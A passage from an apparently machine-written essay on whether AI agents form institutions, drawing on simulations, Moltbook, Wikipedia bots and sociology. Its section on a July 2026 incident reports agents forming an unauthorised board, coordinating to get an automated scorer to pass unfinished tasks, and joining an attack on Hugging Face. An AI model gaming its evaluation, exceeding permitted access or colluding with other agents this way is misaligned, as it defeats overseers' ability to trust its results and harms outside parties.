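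Suppose all four houses do provide their surplus and the 20-kilowatt-hour battery now holds 12. The formula assumes equal shares, but in the institution the houses have to request energy. Their controllers first vote on whether to serve demands in order of arrival or to ration. They choose rationing because the battery is less than three-quarters full. Each house's ration is 12/4 = 3 kilowatt-hours.

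| Kilowatt-hours | House A | House B | House C | House D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provides | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Demands | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Receives as its allocation | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Takes | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.6 |

The monitor happens to check house D and reports the extra 0.6 kilowatt-hours. The check uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours, leaving 0.3. The head then bars D from making demands for five rounds. D can appeal, and the head will lift the sanction if nobody has reported D in the previous 30 rounds.

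### How long the systems lasted

The main tests left out provision, and an outside source refilled the pool at a rate that changed every 50 steps. Each run had 100 members and 20 outsiders, half of whom stole from the pool, and lasted up to 500 steps. Pitt and colleagues did 100 runs for each combination of principles.

| Members' behaviour | Principles | How long the pool lasted |
|---|---|---|
| All keep to the rules | 1 | About 140 steps |
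| | 1–2 | More than twice as long in a fifth of runs |
| | 1–3 | All 500 steps in every run |
| Half may take too much, and some make honest mistakes | 1–3 | Under 140 steps in four-fifths of runs, little over 300 in the rest |
| | 1–4 | All 500 steps in nearly every run, but far more than 50 members expelled |
| | 1–5 | All 500 steps in every run, with many more members left |
| | 1–6 | All 500 steps in nearly every run, with the most members left |

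Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for a lasting institution. The differences are large, but "necessary" is too strong. Adding the sixth principle kept more members in, but a few pools ran out, whereas none did without it. The team also added the principles in order, so they never tested, for example, appeals without graduated sanctions.

Another possible explanation for the benefit of voting is that the members decided more often. They voted at every step, while in the runs without the third principle an outside party chose between queueing and rationing by the same procedure but only every 50 steps. An outsider who decided just as often might have done as well.

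The penalties worked partly because the programmers let agents become more compliant after a sanction. Monitoring also used resources. When the monitor checked a tenth of the members at every step, the ten checks used 500 units, as much as ten members usually demanded. With this monitoring, the pool ran out within 150 steps in every run when all the members were honest. When half the members took too much, the same monitoring cut the share of runs that failed from 100 to 30 per cent.

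Pitt and colleagues report that in separate experiments that included provision, the institutions held up even when the agents were initially inclined to contribute nothing.

### Seven principles for AI agents

The agents in those simulations could cheat only in ways that a programmer had written. Language-model agents have more options, and their operators can copy or replace them. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes seven principles for populations of such agents and illustrates them with scientific publishing.

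1. **Reciprocal provision.** Whoever benefits from a common good has to contribute to it. A journal could charge credits for submitting a paper and award them for good reviews.
2. **Accountable and contestable authority.** Editors keep their position only if they perform well. They record their reasons, and authors can appeal to somebody independent.
3. **Functional differentiation.** Decisions that need different standards stay separate, such as whether a finding is sound and whether it deserves attention.
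4. **Epistemic pluralism and independence.** Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and they write their assessments before reading one another's.
5. **Criticism and correction.** The journal rewards replications and challenges, and its record shows whether a published claim still stands.
6. **Human direction and delegated autonomy.** People decide the goals and the acceptable risks, and the agents decide how to pursue the goals.
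7. **Learning and adaptation.** The people in charge compare different rules by experiment and revise them.

The evidence for these principles comes from research on human institutions. Törnberg presents them as propositions to test and warns that they may not work for machines. He opens with an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission, but this shows at most that such populations need rules, not that these rules would work. He designed and runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that applies five of the principles, but reports no results. He proposes giving matched populations of agents the same models and tasks under different rules. One such comparison could show whether compulsory reviewing improves the reviews or just produces more superficial ones. Experiments with rules against collusion, which belong with machine markets, come closer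 to testing the general idea.

The fourth principle has no counterpart in Ostrom's list, and it is well suited to machines. Ten reviewers running on one model may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence. The second principle is harder to apply, because a penalty has little effect on an agent whose operator can replace it with a copy. MoltJournal therefore holds the operators accountable, which is sensible but means that people bear the consequences, as M-Kopa's solar customers do.

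### When machines change the rules

Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily matters such as who gets how much power. Collective-choice rules determine how members change the operational rules, and constitutional rules determine who can change the collective-choice rules. In the system that Pitt and colleagues designed, members can vote on how to divide the resource and on how to count some of their votes. The role of head and the final voting method stay fixed, and the system has no constitutional rules.

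In the tests, members chose only between queueing and rationing. They usually voted for queueing when the pool was more than three-quarters full, and the pool's level was usually enough to predict the result. The machines decided which rule applied each time, but people had written both rules and, in effect, the reasons for choosing between them.

Other formal systems go further. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes a logic in which an agent can have "normative power", the ability to establish a norm by sending a message. The norm need not come from a predefined list. Somebody still has to give the agent this power, but that person is not necessarily the author of every norm the agent establishes. A town council, for example, makes its own by-laws under powers it received from a parliament. Similarly, if machines drafted a rule that no person had thought of, adopted it and enforced it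 on newcomers, it would be odd to call the programmer its author.

The two lists of principles conflict over control. Ostrom's seventh says that outside authorities should not challenge a community's control of its own institutions. Törnberg's sixth gives people, who are outsiders to a population of machines, the final say over its purposes. The simulation met Ostrom's condition only because it included no outsiders. On a real street, controllers running on language models might agree that a house that provides nothing at noon gets half a ration in the evening, but the owners could cancel that rule the next morning.

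## Institutions said to have arisen among AI agents

Programmers wrote the rules for the auction, the robot traffic and the shared battery. In other cases, nobody designed an institution for the machines, but an observer later reported that one had formed. The evidence is usually a large record of edits or messages, and such activity is easy to misread as social life.

### Wikipedia's editing bots

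Volunteers on Wikipedia run programs, called bots, that make repetitive edits such as repairing links. In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues measured how often these bots undid one another's edits between 2001 and 2010. The bots seemed to be feuding, since they often undid one another's edits, some pairs did so for years, and the undoing was mutual more often than it was among human editors.

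R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker replied the same year. They examined what the edits were for and concluded that the great majority were routine and productive work. Redirects, the pages that send readers from an alternative title to the right article, show how such work can be mistaken for conflict. Suppose the page "Heat pumps" sends readers to "Heat pump". An editor renames the article "Heat pump (device)", and a bot updates the redirect. A year later another editor restores the old name, and a second bot points the redirect back. The redirect page is now identical to its earlier version, so a program that searches for undone edits records that the second bot reverted the first, although each bot was only responding to the article's new name.

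Two members of the original team, Milena Tsvetkova and Taha Yasseri, later co-wrote *Human-machine social systems*, which uses Wikipedia as its example of cooperation and coordination rather than conflict.

On this reading, the bots' pattern fails the first test because each bot's program and the editors' renaming explain its edits without reference to the other bot. A bot also loses nothing when another program undoes its edit. Wikipedia does enforce rules on bots, but the rules come from people, and volunteers approve each bot before it runs and can block it if it misbehaves.

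### Two simulated societies from 2024

*Project Sid* (2024), from Altera, put up to a thousand language-model agents into the video game Minecraft. In one experiment, the researchers gave the agents a constitution that taxed their belongings and could be amended by vote. They also instructed a few agents to campaign for or against the tax. The other agents generally paid the tax, responded to the campaigners, voted on amendments and changed what they paid afterwards. In separate runs, agents without assigned jobs took up different ones, such as farming, mining and guarding. The agents themselves contributed only this division of labour and the content of the amendments.

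*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested Thomas Hobbes's theory that people in constant conflict would submit to a sovereign in return for safety. Its agents needed food and land, and they could farm, trade or rob one another. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), summarising the result in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, write that the agents at first competed as if one's gain had to be another's loss, then gradually learned to cooperate and formed a social contract. But the program already let agents submit to a stronger agent for protection, leaving them to choose when and to whom. They also ran on a language model whose training text very probably included discussions of Hobbes.

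These models were much weaker than today's, so the simulations are weak evidence of what current agents would do. They are still a useful reminder to check which actions the agents were permitted before crediting them with creating an institution.

### Governance by word count on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Like Reddit, it has communities on particular topics (called submolts), comments, votes and a reputation score called karma. People can read it, but can post only through an AI assistant. Most of the agents also work as personal assistants or programmers, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) compares them to software developers who answer questions on a help forum alongside their jobs. Moltbook is a more interesting case than either simulation because nobody gave its agents a constitution.

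Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, analysed a nine-day archive ending on 5 February, in which 27,269 agents produced 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. The study reports that governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion appeared within three to five days. It describes a two-day phase in which agents mostly introduced themselves, a second phase in which talk of governance and economy grew, and a "stable society" from the fifth day.

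Zhang and colleagues searched every post and comment for keywords in ten categories to detect these things. Five of the categories illustrate the results.

| Category | Mentions | Human parallel given in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 99,952 | Political systems |
| Economy | 99,379 | Markets and trade |
| Cooperation | 81,219 | Mutual aid |
| Conflict | 74,138 | War and argument |
| Religion | 19,988 | Organised belief |

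A keyword search can show that agents wrote about governance, but not that anyone governed. If "vote" is one of the keywords, a proposal to hold an election or a complaint about the site's voting button counts as much as an actual election.

Repetition makes the totals even harder to interpret. Slightly more than half of the comments were exact copies of some template, and one text appeared 10,637 times. If that text contained even one governance word, it would account for over a tenth of the governance mentions. The ten busiest accounts wrote nearly half of all the comments. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with cryptocurrency. Their search flagged 55.5 per cent of posts, partly because the name of a digital token, MOLT, is also part of the site's name. They acknowledge that keywords may over-count or under-count social phenomena.

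The religions are a better candidate for an institution than the word counts. Agents created about 50 communities on religious themes. The best known, Crustafarianism, had a lobster god, five tenets and a doctrine that consciousness resembles moulting. Some agents took up this shared body of text, but the community had 51 subscribers, about 0.2 per cent of the agents in the archive. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether its members were coordinating around a belief or reproducing patterns from their training data.

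### Who was posting

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop. Software does send every post, but a person may have decided what the post would say, since an owner can tell an assistant to found a religion.

Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours. Because software can run at any hour, they take this as indirect evidence that people run most of the agents interactively. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, because an agent running on its owner's laptop would show the same daily rhythm even if the owner did nothing except close the laptop at night.

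Stronger evidence comes from accounts that appear to be under common control. About 13.7 per cent of the agents showed at least one sign of this, such as numbered names, identical posts or matching hours of activity. One group had 141 numbered variants of the same name. In the largest operation, 136 accounts posted the same instruction for creating a digital token 2,411 times. Agreement among such accounts fails the first test, because one operator's choice explains it.

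The number of registered accounts is also a poor guide to the size of the society. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* reproduces a later view of the homepage, which shows more than 2.8 million agents and about 1.5 million posts. Even if every post came from a different agent, at least four in ten accounts would never have written a post.

### The same study's doubts

Zhang and colleagues themselves call what they found an "illusion of sociality". Of the comments, 88.8 per cent replied to the original post rather than to another comment. No chain of replies went deeper than four levels, while threads on Reddit often go deeper than ten. Only 4.1 per cent of the links between agents ran in both directions.

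This last figure should be interpreted carefully, because Wikipedia's bots responded to one another's edits more often than people did, yet were not in conflict. Reciprocity is not good evidence of an institution, nor is it necessary for one. For example, a customer may follow a shop's rules for years without the owner ever replying.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the agents that wrote most about consciousness and identity interacted least, but their figures don't quite support this. They divided agents with at least three posts into four groups by how much of this language each agent used. The top group averaged 22 interaction partners, fewer than the next group's 35 but more than the 18 of the group that used it least.

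The communities' short lives are more relevant to the question. Among communities that received at least one post, the median lifespan was 1.8 hours. Most of these ended within a few hours and did not outlast a change of members. The nine-day period is too short to tell how the rest would have fared.

### Did anyone on Moltbook enforce a norm?

A later study, *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), makes the stronger claim. It followed 148,000 agents over roughly the first month and concludes that agents respond strongly to social rewards, converge on the norms of particular communities and "actively enforce them" across community boundaries. If the convergence holds up, it is the best evidence from Moltbook for the second test, that a pattern shapes newcomers.

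Manik and Wang reached a related conclusion from 39,026 posts. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that they found language urging some action in about 18 per cent of the posts, yet few toxic replies, and concluded that agent communities seemed to regulate themselves. But a model trained to be polite will write few toxic replies whether or not a community regulates it, so the rarity of such replies doesn't show that the agents developed a norm together.

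When an agent scolds another for posting advertisements, that is evidence of a norm, but it is a sanction only if it leaves the offender worse off. Votes and karma are the obvious ways to do that on Moltbook, and Zhang and colleagues' data give some idea of how well votes worked during the first nine days.

Posts with cryptocurrency words scored 34 on average, against 96 for the rest, which looks like disapproval. The low scores evidently didn't deter the accounts promoting the token, which posted their message 2,411 times for an average score of 1.3. Posts that the researchers flagged as attempts to manipulate or exploit other agents scored six times as high as normal ones. About 7.5 per cent of the replies to these posts warned against them or reported them, 4.9 per cent complied, and 17 per cent discussed them as philosophy.

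The scores are suspect. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, or about 27 for every agent in the archive, and another popular post described a flaw in the voting system that a program could exploit by sending many votes at once. This also weakens another study's finding, cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), that the top tenth of posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes, since that concentration might reflect who had a voting script rather than what agents admired.

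In March 2026 Meta acquired Moltbook. *Governance by Design* (2026) argues that this put the main social network for agents under a single corporate owner, and that such sites have no way to build the agents' norms into governing institutions. An agent can propose a law in a post, and others can praise it, but Meta decides what the software permits.

### A message board that nobody had authorised

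In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them came to share a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined a single attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on it with a third from Redwood Research. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. This was a large advantage over studies of Moltbook, where researchers saw posts but not what led to them.

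Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete by the permitted method. They came to share the aim of finding a general way to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway. The first message on the main board, on the evening of 8 July, was a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Over the whole period, agents shared information or ideas in about 37,000 messages, asked questions or made requests in 19,000, and coordinated the work in 3,800.

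An organisation of sorts followed, with several recognisable roles.

| Role | What the agent did | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Divided up the work and assigned it | One sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active |
| Owner | Took charge of a project or a shared file | Other agents often waited for the owner before changing anything |
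| Recruiter | Found agents for risky experiments | Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and sometimes pressed them hard |
| Volunteer | Ran an experiment that could ruin its own task | Several ended their own runs this way while sending useful results to the board |

Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to a single coordinator.

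The coordinator had in effect inherited its position. It joined about ten hours after the board opened, with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and left the research to it. In its reasoning, the coordinator called the founder its predecessor, although the two were separate runs with no earlier contact.

### How the mailbox caught on

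METR could trace one of the board's conventions, the use of personal mailboxes, almost from its origin. As the list of messages grew, agents had trouble finding the replies meant for them. On the evening of 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but no other agent ever put anything in it. About five hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, created its own and asked others to reply there. It then tried to leave a message for another agent and found that agent had no mailbox.

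The colleague wrote to the new mailbox about five hours later, and by 11 July each had one. In another case, one agent set up a mailbox and a second inspected it within seven minutes. The second agent noted in its reasoning that it would use this new convention and created its own mailbox, which eventually held 124 entries. In all, nearly 20,000 messages used mailboxes.

The first two agents had the same idea separately, which isn't surprising because about 95 per cent of the agents ran on one unreleased OpenAI model. But the later agent's reasoning shows that it adopted the practice after seeing another agent use it. The evidence that the mailbox passes the second test is therefore stronger than any from Moltbook.

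### Holds, vetoes and promises

Agents also had to avoid spoiling one another's work on shared files. They began to write HOLD to tell others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal. In Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, a hold is a norm because it forbids other agents to change a file until the owner releases it, but states no penalty (an "or else") for violating it.

Sometimes this worked well. In one team, an agent that METR calls B owned a shared file. The file disappeared, and B didn't answer. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated to restore it, asking in its reasoning, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" D looked for a precedent and found that another agent had waited and then acted. D announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D and resumed control of the file. Another agent asked the board whether it could email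 a stranger for access to some data. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (getting something by deceiving people), and the first dropped the idea.

In other cases the system did little to constrain agents. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold. In its reasoning, it called the culprit reckless or malign, and it planned to restore the work and post a veto. A third noted that many agents were violating a hold and that it would keep observing it anyway. METR's account describes complaints and repairs like these, but no case in which an agent was penalized for breaking a hold.

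The closest the agents came to pressuring one another was over a promise. One agent had agreed to an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent made no threats but urged it to honour the commitment, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". In its reasoning, the reluctant agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness and decided to go ahead, though METR couldn't confirm that it did. Munindar Singh wanted machine messages to work in much this way, by creating public commitments that a third party can point to.

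The agents may have had little need for threats. METR noticed no free-riding, and most agents shared discoveries that didn't help their own tasks. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, which could explain much of their willingness to help. Sanctions matter most when some members of a group would rather not help, so they are unlikely to be found among agents trained to do so.

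### A false belief and a rule about orders

Much of the cooperation depended on a mistaken belief. The agents had found a way to produce the answers to their tasks without doing the work, but they believed that the scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had seen its answer this way. They called such agents "poisoned" and warned newcomers against becoming poisoned. Recruiters told poisoned agents that they had nothing to lose by volunteering. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on any such check.

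This looks more like a social fact, in Bülbül's sense, than anything on Moltbook. The label existed on the board, where newcomers learned it, and it influenced who would sacrifice a run. But the agents had taken the idea of the check from a published paper about the test, and they feared a penalty from the scorer rather than from each other. No such penalty existed.

The last convention to appear, signing messages digitally, came closest to a rule. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action. An important coordinator then announced that future orders to proceed would need a digital signature. To sign, an agent keeps one numerical key secret and publishes a matching one. Only the secret key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the published key. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages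 in the period METR studied.

Under this policy, an unsigned order doesn't count, much as a demand from a non-member didn't count in Pitt and colleagues' simulation. Losing the power to give orders could work as a mild consequence for failing to sign, but only if recipients check signatures. Some did, though METR also found an agent that seemed to act on a signed message without verifying the signature.

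Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators, probably because something outside the board ended their runs. Work continued on a smaller scale, and the coordinator behind the signatures was prominent the next day. After 13 July a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the earlier agents' practice of signing. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that a practice outlasted its first users, but METR didn't investigate it because OpenAI had set 13 July as the end of the study period.

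METR's account has other weaknesses. The investigators had six days on site, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and METR warns that these agents may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was. The investigators at first mistook "PHASEONE", an agent's name that appeared all over the board, for a stage in a collective plan.

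### The cases against the four tests

| Case | Not reducible to one machine | Shapes newcomers | Breaches have consequences | Outlasts its members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's bots | No | No | Not among the bots | Only as long as people run them |
| 2024 simulations | Yes | Hardly tested | Only by means that people supplied | Hardly tested |
| Moltbook | Doubtful, given the shared operators | Reported for some norms | Scolding and low scores, with little sign of a cost | Most communities lasted hours |
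| July 2026 board | Yes | Yes | Complaints, repairs and perhaps ignored orders | For a few days, on limited evidence |

The Wikipedia case mostly involved maintenance. Agents on Moltbook talked a great deal about institutions and, if Feng and colleagues are right, developed some norms. The agents of July 2026 had working roles, conventions that spread by imitation, and norms that many of them followed despite some disadvantage to themselves. They did coordinate, and METR judges that they achieved things no single agent of similar ability was likely to manage, although the agents never found the general method they were looking for.

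None of the cases shows machines using sanctions to enforce their own rules. The July agents may have used none because they ran so briefly and were so willing to help. The origin of their rules is less of an obstacle to calling them institutions than it was in the simulations, since nobody is known to have told the agents to use holds, mailboxes or signatures. These are old ideas from human offices and software teams, but the agents chose them, adapted them to the board and changed the rules for signatures after something had gone wrong.

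## Whether interaction between machines is social

The agents on the July 2026 message board divided up work, made promises and pressed one another to keep them. A sociologist could read every message and still deny that any of this was social, because some definitions of the word exclude machines whatever they do. What counts as evidence also depends on the definition. The message log is enough if social life consists of messages, but if it requires minds, an investigator has to examine what goes on inside an agent.

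### Weber's cyclists

Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, held that an action is social if the person doing it attaches a meaning to it and that meaning takes account of how others behave. In one of his examples, an accidental collision between two cyclists is like an event in nature, but the cyclists are acting socially if they swerve to avoid each other or argue afterwards. People who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain are not acting socially, because each responds only to the rain.

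The charger that waits for the heat pump looks rather like a cyclist who swerves. It changes what it does because of what another party is about to do. The argument that it still isn't acting socially has three premises:

1. An action is social only if the actor attaches a meaning to it that takes account of others.
2. Only a subject, a being for whom things can mean something, can attach a meaning to an action.
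3. The charger is not a subject.

The first premise is a definition, so one can only adopt or replace it. The third premise is safe to accept for a charger with a fixed program, but harder to establish for a language model, which can write down a reason for waiting and then act on it. However, nobody has shown that the reason means anything to the model.

Weber thought that an artefact, such as a machine, can be understood only through the meaning that people give to making or using it. If an owner sets her charger to wait so that a neighbour on the same cable keeps his heating, her choice of setting is a social action, and the charger carries it out every night. Much of the communication between machines is part of social life in this way, but the social actions are those of the owners.

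According to The Washington Spectator, the sociologist Alan Wolfe raised a related objection in 1991, arguing that machines lack the human capacity to interpret ambiguous situations. As a claim about ability, this is now hard to defend, since one agent on the July 2026 board looked for a precedent before it restored a shared file. If Wolfe meant that interpreting requires a subject, his objection reduces to Weber's second premise.

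### Searle on tickets and symbols

The philosopher John Searle argued that institutions rest on rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of card counts as a train ticket on a particular railway, though nothing in the card itself makes it one. This status gives the holder a right to travel and the inspector a duty to let her, and it lasts only as long as people collectively accept it.

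The signatures on the July board seem to fit the formula, because a signed message counted as a valid order among those agents. Searle would object to the word "accept". In his best-known thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and gives sensible answers to questions in Chinese by looking up the symbols in a rulebook. The man doesn't understand the answers, and Searle thought a computer doesn't understand its answers either. Morgan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, summarises Searle's view as a contrast between a person's aware use of language and a machine's "mindless symbolic manipulation". On his view, if accepting a status requires understanding it, agents can't accept one, and their signatures create an institution only if people treat them as doing so.

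Unlike the person in Searle's Chinese room, a heat pump's controller has a thermometer and a compressor, so its symbol for cold is connected to the cold. Searle answered this objection by saying that a sensor only passes more symbols into the room. Many philosophers find his answer weak, because one could say much the same about the nerve signals that reach a brain.

Acceptance can also be defined by behaviour, so that a party accepts a status if it treats X as Y, expects others to do the same and objects when they don't. Some of the July agents came close to this, and the definition of an institution used here requires no more than this kind of acceptance. A population of machines could therefore pass all four tests and still have no institution in Searle's sense.

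### Luhmann's three parts

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann defined society as consisting of communications rather than people. Each communication connects to earlier and later ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and Artificial Sociality*, Menshikov, Komarova and colleagues (2024) conclude that the basis of sociality is communication, "not consciousness or even intelligence".

A communication in Luhmann's sense has three parts. Suppose the outdoor thermometer reports −2 °C.

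1. The information is what it reports, out of everything it might have reported: −2 and not 5.
2. The message is the act of reporting, which involves further choices, such as when to report and to whom.
3. Understanding occurs when the receiver distinguishes the information from the act of reporting it, and a further communication can build on that.

Understanding in this sense doesn't have to be correct. Someone who mistakes a joke for an insult has understood enough for the conversation to go on.

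An ordinary controller does not reach understanding. When it receives −2, it runs the pump for longer, just as it would if the number came from a sensor on its own circuit board. A controller with Nitti's trust scores comes a little closer, because it distinguishes the reading from the device that sent it. But the score measures only the device's reliability, and the controller cannot consider why the device sent the reading.

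Language-model agents can go further. Suppose the charger's agent writes that the car has to leave at six, and the heat pump's agent asks whether this is in the owner's calendar or is just an excuse to go first. The question presupposes a difference between the departure time and the reason for mentioning it. If showing this distinction in a reply counts as understanding, these agents understand.

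Luhmann would probably not have gone this far. He held that communication depends on minds at every step, because only minds can perceive. In his view, roughly, communication needs consciousness to continue but is not made of it.

### Artificial sociality

*Toward an Agent Agnostic Transmission Model* (2020) points out that communication research has mostly treated machines as things that help or hinder messages between people. The German sociologist Thomas Malsch gave machines a larger role in 1998, when he introduced the term "artificial sociality" for a communication network in which other agents take part along with people, and sometimes instead of them, with the internet as their medium. The term therefore includes communication among machines alone, but not two friends chatting online, since both are human.

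Menshikov and colleagues combine Malsch's definition with Luhmann's theory to argue that if society consists of communication, and communicators need not feel joy or fear, then a network of messages between machines can be social too. The argument is valid, but it leaves out Luhmann's requirement that minds be involved somewhere.

They were more cautious about the AI of 2024, which they thought had no real understanding. They also called AI tools objects of communication but not yet its subjects, because the tools never started a conversation with a person. That reason no longer holds, at least between machines, since the July board began with one agent's request for ideas.

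Menshikov and Komarova also asked ChatGPT who had introduced the term "artificial sociality". They got a satisfactory answer only on the third attempt, after they had supplied the name. By Luhmann's standard, which is evidently easy to meet, the two failed attempts were also communication because each led to another question.

In a later article, Menshikov and Komarova (2025), in *Искусственная социальность* ("Artificial sociality"), distinguish five forms.

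| Form | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitative | Gives simple, fixed responses | An answering machine |
| Assistive | Helps with a task | A navigation program |
| Hybrid interactive | Filters what people see of one another | A recommendation system |
| Agent-initiated | Starts and organises exchanges | A program that sets off chains of notifications |
| Autonomous | Deals mainly with other machines | A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which runs its rules as programs |

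The autonomous form is the relevant one here, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. One of Menshikov and Komarova's three signs of artificial sociality is social legitimation, meaning that people treat the machine as a partner and expect it to play a role. If no people take part, it is unclear who could do this. A DAO is also a doubtful example of the autonomous form, because in many DAOs people who hold the organisation's digital tokens vote on its decisions.

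The Russian sociologist E. P. Tavokin rejects the idea that interaction between machines can be social. He wrote in 2019 that sociality "can only be natural", a remark quoted in *Artificial sociality in the human-machine interaction* (Komarova, Lonska and colleagues, 2021). This definition excludes machines regardless of how they interact.

Komarova and colleagues go to the other extreme and count sociality as artificial wherever people deal with one another through explicit if-then rules, as when a bank clerk processes a loan. They trace it back to writing and archives. Their statistical test used scores for national culture to predict whether a country had a high or low potential for human-machine interaction, and it was right for 47 of 54 countries. But they measured that potential by the adoption of information technology and by digital skills, so the result may help explain which countries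 adopt computers readily, but it is not evidence about how computers interact with one another.

### What people expect of a relation

In *Post-human sociality*, Maccarini studies relations in which people and machines are partners. He argues that the social quality of these relations depends on the meanings and expectations that people bring to social life, not just on the machines' technical features. He thinks one should neither assume that such relations are social nor deny it in principle.

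One of Maccarini's cases is Sanbot, a robot used in nursery schools in Padua. Teachers reported that the children treated it like another child. Maccarini is cautious about this report, because children humanise all sorts of things in play without taking them for people. He would want to know whether they did anything with the robot that they don't do with a doll.

He also criticises the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who described scientists' absorption in the objects they study as a new form of sociality. In Maccarini's view these relationships are intense, but a relationship need not be social. The same distinction applies to machines. The charger and the heat pump are related because each affects the other's supply, but that alone doesn't make their relation social.

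Maccarini's only mention of robots that deal with one another is in a footnote, so one has to extend his argument to them. If a relation is social because of what people expect from it, then two machines that nobody knows about have no social relation. The relation might become social if the owner came to think of the charger as having made a promise and was indignant when it started early.

His account of human relations also shows how unusual relations between machines are. Among people, neither party can fully control the other, nobody can be present in all their relations at once, and each relation has a history that the parties can't simply erase. Maccarini suspects that artificial partners appeal to people partly because they offer an escape from such limits. Software agents routinely escape them, since an operator can run a thousand copies of an agent in a thousand conversations, or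 delete its record of one. This doesn't prove that their relations aren't social, because Maccarini says his list is not a definition.

*Alternate Sociality* (Rezaev and Tregubova, 2025) is also about relationships that include people. Rezaev and Tregubova use the term "alternate sociality" for the relationships that form when people take part in joint activities with AI agents as well as with each other. The agents imitate goal-oriented behaviour and can strengthen or undermine social relationships. Rezaev and Tregubova look at romance, death, education and health care.

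This definition excludes interaction between two agents alone, but such interaction can affect the relationships it covers. Rezaev and Tregubova say these relationships are unpredictable partly because of the growing number of interactions among algorithms. For example, if two people let their assistants screen possible partners and the assistants reject the match, the two people never meet and may never learn why.

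### Emergence, and why it is not enough

Another approach is to ask what the machines become together. Morgan describes emergence as the appearance of new powers that depend on how parts are organised but do not reduce to the powers the parts had before. In his example, ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water, and nobody could learn this from the separate properties of hydrogen and oxygen.

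Morgan uses the idea to question confident claims about future AI. If one AI system designs another that is smarter in some new way, we can't conclude that the new system lacks awareness just because the original code had none. A similar argument applies to safety, since the second system may not keep the concern for people that designers built into the first. This weakens Weber's third premise and Searle's argument only slightly, because it shows that awareness can't be ruled out in advance but gives no reason to think it has appeared.

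Morgan's argument is about single systems, though his definition of emergence also fits groups. The charger and battery that switch on and off all afternoon do something together that neither would do alone. The same is true of hydrogen and oxygen when they form water, so emergence alone does not make a group social.

Morgan also discusses the position a community gives a machine, including its rights and obligations. He imagines an AI system whose task is to achieve the best that people could hope for. It calculates that it could do this more effectively as a legal person, and claims that status without any concept of a right. At present, harming such a system is damage to property. If a court granted the claim, the system's place in society would change, regardless of what, if anything, was happening inside it. Two such systems might then make a contract that a court would enforce. People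 would have created that possibility by changing the law, which is closer to Searle's collective acceptance than to emergence.

Bülbül considers only the pattern, not what the agents are. An artificial social fact differs from water in that it can shape the behaviour of other agents, and the naming-game results are Bülbül's main evidence that such patterns exist. Bülbül regards the warning against humanising AI as an advantage for research, because researchers can measure a convention without first deciding whether the agents understand it.

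That warning draws on a 2025 article in *Science*, in which Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that large AI models are better understood as cultural and social technologies than as humanlike subjects. They compared the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use what many others know. A market price, for example, condenses the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers but doesn't itself know anything. On this view, two language-model agents that negotiate are recombining material that people produced.

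Farrell and colleagues' view of models as a technology is a good reply to anyone who takes the agents' fluent talk of trust or religion on Moltbook as proof of a society. It is less effective against Bülbül, who doesn't claim that the agents are subjects. Markets and bureaucracies are themselves institutions, with effects that nobody in them chose. A network of models could be a technology in that sense and still produce a pattern that constrains every agent in it.

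### Four conditions

These positions suggest that machine interaction is at most conditionally social, meaning that it counts as social only if some stated condition holds. The phrase is a description and not an established term. The nearest wording in this literature is Komarova and colleagues' "conditionally 'artificial' cultures", which refers to countries. Four conditions recur in the arguments:

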